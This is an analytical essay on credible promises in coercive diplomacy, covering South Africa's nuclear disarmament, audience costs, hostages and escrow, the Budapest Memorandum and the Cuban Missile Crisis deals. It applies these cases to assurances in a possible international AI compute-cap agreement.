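Between 1977 and 1985 the threatened punishment became more severe, but South Africa stopped making concessions, which is the opposite of what a theory based only on threats would predict. Foreign lenders had called in loans by the mid-1980s, and from 1975 to 1991 the economy grew more slowly than the population. Still, when senior ministers and officials reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985, they kept their plan for seven weapons and would not consider signing the NPT.

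In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto of a law that was mainly meant to end apartheid but also banned nuclear cooperation with South Africa until it signed the NPT. That year Pik Botha told an American envoy that his government might join the treaty with "serious reservations". The envoy rejected any conditions and warned that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform, so signing the treaty alone would have gained South Africa little.

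F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to give way on both issues. South Africa ratified the treaty on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions imposed by the 1986 law the same day. Pauly doesn't present this as a successful assurance, although it looks like one. He thinks the government dismantled its weapons mainly because it did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them. His list of 15 coercive successes still includes South Africa's disarmament. Without it, the success rate would be 14 in 21, or 67 per cent.

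### Would South Africa have refused anyway?

South Africa had reasons to want nuclear weapons that no American promise about sanctions could remove. Soviet weapons and Cuban troops had arrived in nearby Angola, and no great power had promised to defend South Africa. In the earlier model, if V is greater than P, the harm from the punishment, a target that expects no reward will defy the threat even if it is sure that defiance will be punished and fully trusts the assurance.

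Pauly replies that fear of the Soviet Union explains why South Africa wanted the bomb but doesn't fully explain why it resisted pressure to sign the treaty for so long. These questions are hard to separate, because a government that badly wants nuclear weapons has an obvious reason to refuse a treaty that forbids them.

A meeting in May 1981 comes closest to testing the two explanations. Reagan made clear to Pik Botha that he would not press for majority rule, which temporarily separated apartheid from the nuclear dispute. Botha still refused to sign, because signing would end speculation that South Africa had the bomb, and he regarded that speculation as a valuable deterrent. This suggests that the demand itself was unacceptable. But Reagan had also relaxed the nuclear pressure, settling for a promise that South Africa would not test a device without first consulting Washington. The threat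 was therefore weak when the assurance was fairly strong, and Congress had tied the two disputes together by the time the threat became severe. South Africa never faced severe pressure over its nuclear programme alone, which is the situation that would best test Pauly's theory.

South African officials' accounts are useful evidence, but some are more reliable than others. The embassy's 1977 report was private and written at the time. Buys and several nuclear scientists gave their accounts afterwards, when they had a motive to blame foreign hostility for a programme they had chosen to build. Officials also disagreed with one another. In September 1988 the foreign ministry recommended signing the NPT, partly because it believed the nuclear strategy had increased the pressure on South Africa. The ministry evidently saw some benefit in signing while apartheid was still in place.

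If a government rejects a compute cap, it could be similarly hard to tell why. It may expect sanctions whatever it does, or it may value its AI programme more than anything on offer. A better assurance could help in the first case. In the second, the coercers would need to ask for less, offer more or threaten something worse.

A target that asks what it would receive for complying may doubt the assurances it has been given, since Pauly expects targets in doubt to probe for reassurance. But a target can also ask questions to gain time. South Africa held several rounds of talks with the IAEA about inspections in the mid-1980s and blamed international sanctions when it broke them off in 1987. The historian Robin Möser, whose work Pauly cites, found that South Africa had never intended to accept full inspections.

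## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A promise burdens its maker when it works, as *Credible Commitments* points out, whereas a threat does so when it fails and has to be carried out. An assurance also has to be honored after the target has complied and has less left to bargain with. A target will more readily believe a promise if it can see why breaking it at that point would still hurt the coercer.

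In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) compares the ability to make a binding promise to a company's legal "right" to be sued. Companies don't want to be sued, but lenders would not lend to a company they could not sue. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but has no way to bind himself. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him.

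No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise, so governments have had to find other ways to make a country worse off if it breaks one.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty he will suffer only if he breaks his word, such as the anger of voters who heard him give it. He sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he can't recover, for example to mobilise troops.

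Tying hands and sinking costs can both support a promise of restraint. A president who announces on television that the United States will not sabotage the data centres of any country that keeps to a compute cap ties his hands. If he also pays to bring home the bombers stationed within range of those centres, he sinks a cost.

Money already spent can make a promise more believable, even though it doesn't force anyone to keep it, because an insincere government would have been less willing to spend it. Suppose bringing the bombers home costs 10. A government that wants a lasting agreement worth 20 will pay that, but one that plans to attack next year and gains only 5 from a quiet year in the meantime will not. But if lulling the target would make the attack far more successful, and so add 50, the insincere government would pay the 10 as well, and the withdrawal would not show whether a government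 was sincere.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. One advantage is that a leader who ties his hands is penalized only if he breaks his word. If he publicly promises to leave another state alone, that state may then start cheating, so he has good reason to state the promise's conditions when he makes it.

Treaties can work in both ways. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, separates the commitments that institutions create from the signals that states send by joining them. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the effort of winning those votes is a sunk cost that other governments can observe. The commitment may be weaker than the signal if the treaty is easy to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972, but the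 treaty let either party leave at six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. A state that had cancelled a data centre in return for a treaty promise would want a notice period at least as long as it takes to build the data centre.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states tie their hands much. He argues that leaders dread being dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that leave them a way out. His argument concerns promises to fight and applies less to promises not to fight, which cannot drag anybody into a war. But a promise not to fight can leave a government unable to respond to a danger it didn't foresee, which helps explain why promises of restraint usually include exceptions.

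### Do voters punish a broken promise of restraint?

Political scientists call the penalty leaders face at home for going back on their word an audience cost. Most research on it covers leaders who threaten and then back down. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) also tested the reverse case, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it.

The 2,226 Americans who took an online survey in the summer of 2014 all read that one country had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and in others he said the United States would stay out. He then either sent troops or didn't. Some respondents who read that he had changed course also read that he had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with him.

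| What the president did | Approval if he had said he would do it | Approval if he had said the opposite | Approval if he had said the opposite but cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

Dropping a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. When the president could cite new information, the 12-point drop shrank to 2, too small to distinguish from zero. Public opinion may therefore do little to protect a state that complies, because a government that wants to attack it can usually find some new intelligence to cite.

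After a broken promise to stay out, the share of respondents who thought other countries would disbelieve future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. But the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 after an empty threat. Respondents apparently expected the broken promise to hurt the country's credibility, but were fairly lenient with the president.

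The wording may explain some of that leniency. The president's promise had no conditions, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many respondents took it to mean that he would stay out for the time being. His threat specified what would trigger it, so a breach was easier to recognise. If Levy and colleagues are right, the public might judge a leader more harshly for breaking a promise that named its conditions, such as "no sanctions while inspectors report that the cap is being kept".

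A president might also lose no public support by breaking a promise of restraint. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. It again found a penalty for dropping a threat, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent. On this evidence, audience costs do little to make an American assurance believable. Party loyalty may not weaken them further. *Is There a Trump Effect*, based on an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down, but it tested threats, not promises of restraint.

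### Hostages and collateral

A state can also put something it values where the other side can seize or destroy it. Reiter notes that during the Peloponnesian Wars some Greek city-states exchanged hostages because their oaths to one another were not enough. Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a modern version of this practice, since each superpower's missiles could reach the other's population.

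A state does better to keep its promise when pH is greater than G, where G is what it gains by breaking the promise, H is the value it places on the hostage, and p is the chance that it will be caught and lose the hostage. If cheating is worth 30 and the chance of being caught is one half, the hostage must be worth more than 60. The promiser loses the use of whatever it hands over and risks the holder keeping it without cause.

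Money held by a third party can also make a promise believable. In January 1981 Iran agreed to free 52 Americans it had held for more than a year, and the United States agreed to release Iranian assets it had frozen, but neither wanted to go first. The United States moved nearly $8 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and the money became Iran's once Algeria certified that the captives had left. Each side had to trust only Algeria and the bank. In the 2023 exchange, Qatar held Iran's $6 billion and complied when the United States wanted the money frozen again, so the custodian's independence matters at least as much as the size of the deposit.

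Deposits have some experimental support. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of an overseas base. Reducible costs are paid now, and a state can recover them by doing what it said it would do, much like a refundable deposit. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other three types had to be high. The paper is mostly about threats, so it is only a reasonable guess that a deposit would have the same effect on a promise of restraint.

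In an AI agreement, the deposit could be chips. Suppose the United States and China each placed 100,000 advanced chips in data centres in a third country, where engineers from both countries worked alongside the host's own. Each government could still use its chips remotely for work the agreement allowed. If inspectors found that China had secretly trained a model above the cap, the host would cut off the Chinese chips. If the United States sanctioned or sabotaged China while inspectors were certifying its compliance, the host would cut off the American ones. The second rule is the one that supports an assurance, because a government that punished a compliant state would lose access to its own chips.

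Existing proposals are more modest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor large data centres but leave them where they are, in private hands. That helps with verification, but a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave a data centre, and rates it as highly feasible within two years. The method has a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty. Joint custody would need guards who could stop chips from leaving, as well as cameras.

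Chips have drawbacks as hostages. They lose value as newer ones come out, so each side would have to keep topping up its deposit. A hostage should ideally be valuable to its owner but useless to its holder. Chips are useful to anybody, so the host might be tempted to keep them. An agreement could reduce the temptation by letting the host switch the chips off or destroy them but never run them. Enforcement built into the chips might do this without moving them. Detection is also uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists confidence that nobody is running a secret project on undeclared chips as a significant challenge, and a low p means H has to be very large. If a government believes that one secret training run would make it permanently dominant, G may be greater than the value of any deposit it could make.

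### Guarantors

Civil wars produce an extreme version of the commitment problem. To make peace, rebels usually have to disarm and give up territory, after which the government can do what it likes to them. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

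"Always" here describes only about eight settlements, 20 per cent of the roughly forty civil wars in Walter's data. Outsiders might also prefer to guarantee deals that would have held anyway. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because she found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases and still made renewed war much less likely.

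Walter thought a guarantor needed an interest of its own in upholding the deal, enough force to punish whichever side broke it, and a visible sign that it was willing to use that force, such as troops on the ground. The guarantor pays for all this and may have to fight. Hardly any state or organisation is strong enough to punish the United States or China, so a deal between them would be hard to guarantee in this way. A guarantee is more plausible for a smaller country that limits its AI programme, if a major power has reason to protect it.

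Ukraine's experience shows how much depends on the wording of such a deal. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were left on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept operational control of them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the NPT. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, it signed a memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three powers promised:

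- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten or use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
- not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with an exception for an attack it made in alliance with a nuclear-armed state;
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
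- to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for a breach. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" suggested a military obligation like the one the United States has to its NATO allies. The Ukrainian text used a word that means guarantees. The promise to go to the Security Council was of little use against Russia, which has a veto there.

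In February and March 2014, Russia seized and annexed Crimea. Ukraine asked for consultations. The American and British foreign ministers met Ukraine's in Paris on 5 March, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions. On 19 February 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky again called for consultations under the memorandum, and Russia invaded five days later. The United States and Britain supplied weapons but sent no troops to fight.

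Russia broke its promises not to attack, while the United States and Britain can fairly argue that they did everything they had promised. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence that guarantors fail, because Ukraine never had a guarantor in Walter's sense and the state most likely to attack it was among the signatories. It is better evidence of the risk of trading an irreversible concession for revocable promises. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996 and could not get them back when Russia broke its promises. It is disputed whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, because it would have had to gain control of them and maintain them under intense pressure from Moscow and Washington.

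### Negative security assurances

The Budapest promise not to use nuclear weapons is one of many negative security assurances. Security Council Resolution 984, adopted on 11 April 1995, is the best-known collection of them. At the time, a conference was about to decide whether to extend the NPT, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted to know what they would get for continuing to forgo them.

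The resolution took note of separate statements by the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States, Russia, Britain and France said they would not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, unless such a state attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. China made the same promise without exceptions. The following month the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

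Each power gave up little by making these promises, because it was unlikely to use the option it ruled out. The promises were also easy to revise, since the resolution welcomed the statements without turning them into a treaty. In 2010 the United States dropped the exception about alliances but limited its promise to countries that were meeting their non-proliferation obligations, and it would judge which countries qualified. The promises did not cover conventional weapons, so the invasion of Iraq in 2003 did not violate them.

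A similar assurance for AI would therefore have to specify which attacks it ruled out. A promise not to bomb the data centres of a country that kept to a compute cap would not rule out sabotaging them with malware. The assurance would also need someone other than the promiser to judge whether the country was complying. President John F. Kennedy's 1962 pledge not to invade Cuba raised similar difficulties over wording and conditions.

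### A record of restraint, and how unpredictability damages it

Cebul and colleagues' survey experiment suggested that a state's past restraint makes its next promise somewhat more believable. To build a record of restraint, a state has to give up what it could have gained by exploiting others.

Schelling proposed building trust in small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to continue because the remaining payments are worth more than the gain from stopping. The method fails when one step is so valuable that a state would give up all the later ones for it. States in an AI agreement could exchange incident reports for years and still face that problem when the first data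 centre is due to be dismantled.

Britain and the United States damaged their records in 2011, when they helped to overthrow Qaddafi after he had disarmed. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly finds this puzzling so soon after Qaddafi's fall, and partly credits the Obama administration for separating the nuclear dispute from its quarrels with Iran over missiles and foreign policy. A bad record seems to make assurance harder but not impossible.

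American governments have not put much effort into assurance. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in US national security strategies since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times more threats. When someone asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, he answered, "Take a number." Iran's leaders could not have learned from that how to avoid being invaded next.

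A talk at the American Academy in Berlin (2026) described the United States as increasingly using unpredictability as a strategy and using economic coercion broadly, including against allies. The talk's premise was that credibility depends on how other leaders interpret a country's signals as well as on its record.

The best argument for unpredictability is that it makes an otherwise implausible threat believable. Reiter describes the "mad leader" theory, under which Richard Nixon pretended to be crazy so that North Vietnam would fear what he might do. In the earlier model, the pressure on a target is (t − s)P, where t and s are the chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance, and P is the harm the punishment does to the target. Suppose P is 100. If a predictable leader's threat looks as if it would hurt his own country too much to carry out, t might be 0.3 and s 0.1, so the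 pressure is 20. An erratic leader might raise t to 0.6, but if the target thinks he is just as erratic towards states that comply, s might rise to 0.5 and the pressure would fall to 10. If he seems erratic only in this dispute, s might be 0.2, and the pressure would be 40, twice what the predictable leader exerts.

Roseanne McManus similarly argued in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) that a reputation for madness helps a leader most when he seems to have extreme preferences about a particular issue, and less when he seems extreme or irrational in general.

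American trade policy has tested the general kind on allies. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a deal that capped American tariffs on most of its exports at 15 per cent. The following January, Trump threatened additional tariffs on several EU members because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days, but by then the European Parliament had suspended work on approving the trade deal.

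## How did an assurance help end the Cuban Missile Crisis?

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The United States demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, blockaded the island, and prepared to bomb the sites and invade. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

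By the time Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he had received two American promises. President Kennedy had publicly offered an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, had privately offered a reward by telling the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

### Three days of bargaining

Khrushchev asked for the assurance first. In a private letter of 26 October, translated in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he argued that he had armed Cuba only because it was under constant threat of American attack. He had some grounds for saying so, since the United States had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Khrushchev wrote that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba or support an invasion by others,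 Soviet military specialists would have no need to stay there. He only hinted that he would remove the missiles too.

The next day, in a second letter that Moscow broadcast, Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which borders the Soviet Union. Excerpts published by the State Department show that he proposed matching terms for the two sides. Each superpower would promise the UN Security Council to respect the borders of the other's ally, inspectors would visit both Cuba and Turkey if those countries agreed, and everything would be finished within a month.

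The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that Kennedy's advisers spent part of that Saturday wondering which letter was the real offer. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot.

That evening Kennedy answered the first letter and put off the second. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), which he gave to the press, he offered to end the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba". Both steps depended on UN arrangements to ensure that the missiles left and stayed out. The assurance was narrower than the one Khrushchev had requested, because it did not mention supporting an invasion by others or interfering in Cuba's internal affairs.

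Robert Kennedy met Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin alone the same evening. Dobrynin wrote in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that Kennedy had threatened to bomb the missile sites as a last resort. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if this was the only obstacle. But the president needed at least four to five months to remove the bases, because NATO had formally approved them, and he could say nothing about it in public. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, and called this a request rather than an ultimatum.

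In a broadcast reply on 28 October, Khrushchev accepted the offer not to invade Cuba and did not mention Turkey. In a secret letter the same day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that his public proposals had taken account of Kennedy's agreement on the Turkish bases. Robert Kennedy handed this letter back on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), he confirmed the understanding but refused to put it in writing, because a written record might surface and ruin his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw soldiers from Thailand.

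Robert Kennedy's own record of that meeting, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), contradicts Dobrynin's account. Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be a deal over Turkey, and that Dobrynin had agreed. Either man could have shaded his account, but later testimony favours Dobrynin's. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal. Sorensen had cut this when he edited the diary for publication as *Thirteen Days*. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, prints his admission alongside the rival accounts of the 27 October meeting.

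| Promise | Public or secret? | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union removes its missiles from Cuba | Public | No American invasion | The missiles left in November 1962 |
| The United States ends the blockade | Public | UN arrangements to verify the removal | Kennedy ended it on 20 November 1962, without them |
| The United States does not invade Cuba | Public | UN arrangements to verify the removal and prevent a return | Kennedy never made the pledge formal |
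| The United States removes its missiles from Turkey | Secret | Soviet silence | The last one came down on 24 April 1963 |

In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew about the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later wrote that Robert Kennedy was instructed to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it.

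### The inspection that never took place

Khrushchev had written on 26 October that he was not speaking for Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, and he settled the crisis without consulting him. Castro then refused to let UN inspectors into the country, so the Americans had to count the departing missiles from the air and at sea, where Soviet crews uncovered them on deck.

The Soviet Union removed the missiles, but the UN arrangements on which Kennedy had conditioned his pledge were never set up. On 20 November he told reporters that there would be peace in the Caribbean if offensive weapons stayed out of Cuba under adequate verification and Cuba did not export "aggressive Communist purposes". The second condition was not in his letter of 27 October.

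In a letter of 11 December, excerpted by the State Department, Khrushchev complained that the two sides' obligations were unequal. He had already removed his missiles, ahead of schedule, whereas the American promise had no end date and no one could show that Kennedy had kept it. He asked Kennedy to drop the new reservations and register the commitments with the United Nations, and hoped that the promise would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied three days later that he too needed assurances that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would not commit aggression. The two governments never agreed on a text.

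Even a formal pledge on Kennedy's terms would have left the United States free to harm Cuba in other ways. The United States kept its trade embargo, and in 1963 Kennedy approved new sabotage operations on the island while the CIA continued plotting to kill Castro.

### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

On 4 August 1970 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov asked Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, to confirm that the 1962 understanding still held. Kissinger looked up the letters and told Nixon that the understanding was implicit and "never formally buttoned down". He added that, as far as anyone knew, the Soviets had not brought missiles back to Cuba, and that the United States had not invaded.

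Nixon and Kissinger speculated that the question might be a gesture of goodwill, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The next day an FBI report warned them that exiles in Miami planned to sink a Soviet tanker bound for Cuba. The 1962 letters had not settled whether the United States had to stop such attacks. Kissinger told Vorontsov that the understanding still stood.

Six weeks later, Kissinger (1970) told Nixon in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba* that photographs showed a probable Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. Submarines could bring nuclear missiles back to Cuba without a launch site on land, a possibility Kennedy and Khrushchev had not anticipated in their 1962 letters.

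Kissinger objected, and Dobrynin replied that Moscow would keep to the understanding if Washington did. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* also reports a compromise under which Soviet submarines could still visit Cuban ports, but not in an "operational capacity". The ship that serviced the submarines left Cienfuegos on 10 October.

Later that year Dobrynin confirmed that the Soviet government had no submarine base in Cuba and did not intend to have one. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he also said Moscow regarded the exchanges since August as part of the 1962 understanding. But he would not accept an American list of forbidden activities, because the Soviet Union had not given Washington a matching list of exile operations that the United States must not support. In 1971 the service ship and some submarines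 headed back to Cuba, and Kissinger complained again.

The dispute over a possible breach therefore clarified for both sides what they had agreed. The unsigned promise had lasted through two changes of American president and the fall of Khrushchev. It is harder to tell how much the promise restrained the United States. Once the missiles had gone, an invasion would have been costly and much less urgent, and from 1965 the American army was fighting in Vietnam.

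### Taking the Jupiters out of Turkey

Robert Kennedy's five-month timeline for removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey ended on 27 March 1963, and the last one came down four weeks later. According to the National Security Archive (2023), removing the 15 missiles took so long because the Turkish armed forces saw them as a symbol of America's commitment to defend their country, and American officials could not tell the Turkish military the real reason for the removal.

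Washington described the withdrawal of its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as modernisation. Submarines would patrol the Mediterranean with newer Polaris missiles, which would be harder to destroy than missiles at fixed sites. Washington also reversed planned cuts in military aid to Turkey, promised earlier delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir the day before the dismantling began. It removed 30 Jupiters from Italy as well, so that the Turkish withdrawal would attract less attention. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the official in charge not to ask why he had been given the job.

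### Why did Khrushchev accept such loose promises?

Fear of nuclear retaliation is one possible reason Khrushchev believed Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev warned Kennedy on 26 October that any attack on the Soviet Union would bring the same in return, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that bombing the missile sites would probably lead to Soviet action in Europe. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein point out in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that this admission weakened the American threat by showing how dangerous it would be to carry out. It also strengthened the assurance, since a government that expected an attack on Cuba to lead to war in Europe had good reason not to attack. But Soviet nuclear weapons had not prevented the Bay of Pigs invasion. The risk of retaliation can explain why Khrushchev thought another invasion unlikely, but not why Kennedy's promise made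 it seem less likely than before.

Khrushchev could also have exposed the secret trade, which gave him leverage over the Kennedys, much like the hostages in the previous section. This leverage has three problems as an explanation, though. Robert Kennedy spoke of his fear for his career on 30 October, two days after Khrushchev had announced the withdrawal, although Khrushchev already knew that the president wanted secrecy. By returning the letter, Robert Kennedy also left Moscow with only its own ambassador's account of what he had said. Finally, the leverage covered only the Turkish promise, and publishing that would have embarrassed the Kennedys but done nothing for Cuba.

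A third reason applies only to Turkey. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Kennedy already wanted them out. Khrushchev called their removal "symbolic" in his memoirs. A promise to give up something unwanted is easy to believe, but it is also worth less. The value of this promise to Khrushchev may have been mostly political, since, as Sorensen put it, he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership that they had got something in return.

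Fear of losing control probably best explains why Khrushchev removed the missiles. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission. On the same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear attack. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) suggests that Castro's zeal also helped persuade Khrushchev, and quotes a letter of 26 October in which Castro told him that an American invasion would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever", apparently with nuclear weapons.

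Robert Kennedy added to this fear by mentioning generals who were "itching for a fight". According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Kennedy also warned that the army might overthrow the president. Secretary of State Dean Rusk dismissed this account as a misunderstanding or a deliberate distortion. Dobrynin's cable contains no such warning.

In the earlier model, a military build-up can raise both t and s, the chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance. But the danger of losing control raised t much more than s, because an accident was likely only while armed planes, ships and missile crews faced one another. Schelling called this kind of pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance".

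Khrushchev therefore did not need to trust Kennedy very much. If, to use invented figures, he put the chance of an American attack at 50 per cent with the missiles in Cuba and 20 per cent without them, removing them would cut the risk by 30 points. If an attack could lead to nuclear war, that reduction would outweigh almost anything the missiles were worth to him. His letter of 11 December fits this reading, since he wrote that "we would like to believe" Kennedy would keep his commitments and was still asking for a better promise.

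### Which promise mattered more?

Lebow and Stein credit both the pledge and the Turkish trade, arguing that positive incentives and a cooperative tone succeeded where threats alone might have failed. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) gives most of the credit to the trade. But Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, concluded in *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997) that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before Dobrynin's report of the trade offer reached him.

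Khrushchev's secret letter seems to contradict Fursenko and Naftali's account, since he wrote that he had taken the Jupiter offer into account. But he wrote the letter after the report arrived, and he wanted to hold Kennedy to the offer, so he had a reason to present it as part of the bargain from the start. If Fursenko and Naftali are right, the offer made the retreat easier to defend but did not cause it.

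Historians also disagree about how much the pledge mattered to Khrushchev. If he put missiles in Cuba mainly to protect it, as he claimed, then Kennedy's assurance met his main concern. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow doubted that motive in the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, because the Soviet Union could have defended Cuba without missiles that could reach Washington. If he mainly wanted to make up for America's large lead in nuclear weapons, the pledge gave him little of what he wanted and served chiefly as a respectable reason to withdraw. In either case he needed a way to justify withdrawing, and he had asked for the pledge before the Americans offered it.

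### What the secrecy and the exclusion of Cuba cost

Kennedy told Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that he had refused to trade the bases in Turkey. In December 1962 a magazine article by two of his friends quoted Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had blinked. The article also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured the trade. The historian Gregg Herken found that Kennedy had pencilled in the Munich line himself. McNamara and Rusk assured Congress that there had been no deal, and the surviving officials kept denying it until the late 1980s.

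This made it look to generations of readers as if threats alone had worked. Anyone who counted successful threats during those years would have left out the reward. The image also lasted inside government. The subject line of a 1970 White House memo, the State Department's *Cienfuegos*, refers to the other side blinking and then "making massive increases" in its forces. It is much harder to show that the false account led any president to make a particular threat.

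The lie also lost the United States some trust among its allies. Italian leaders suspected a trade by January 1963, and when their prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, raised the possibility, Kennedy and McNamara denied it. In 1970 the former Turkish leader İsmet İnönü told his parliament that Turkey had learned of an American deal with Moscow.

Cuba had no say in the agreement that decided its safety. On 28 October Khrushchev wrote to ask Castro not to sabotage the agreement, and two days later he wrote again to explain it. Castro made five demands, including an end to the embargo and the return of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and won none of them. He also refused to admit inspectors, which gave Washington a lasting reason to say that its pledge not to invade was conditional. The United States and China could have the same problem if they settled a dispute over data centres in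 a third country without consulting its government, which could refuse to admit inspectors.

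## Why does promised sanctions relief often fail to arrive?

Kennedy ended the blockade of Cuba by giving an order to his own navy. Economic sanctions are usually harder to lift, because a president can't repeal a law alone or make a bank accept a customer. So even when a government sincerely promises relief, the target may still face much of the punishment after it complies.

The earlier model can cover this with a small change. Once sanctions are in force, a target that defies can expect them to continue, so t is 1. Suppose the sanctions cost it 100, and complying would recover only 40. The remaining loss of 60 has the same effect as s = 0.6, so the pressure to comply is 40 instead of 100. A target that had to give up something worth 50 would refuse, even if it trusted the coercer completely.

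### Sanctions that outlast their purpose

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union made it hard for its citizens, especially Jews, to leave. The US Congress responded with the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. It denied normal trade relations, which mainly means ordinary tariff rates, to countries with nonmarket economies that restricted emigration. The president could waive the ban, but only for a year at a time.

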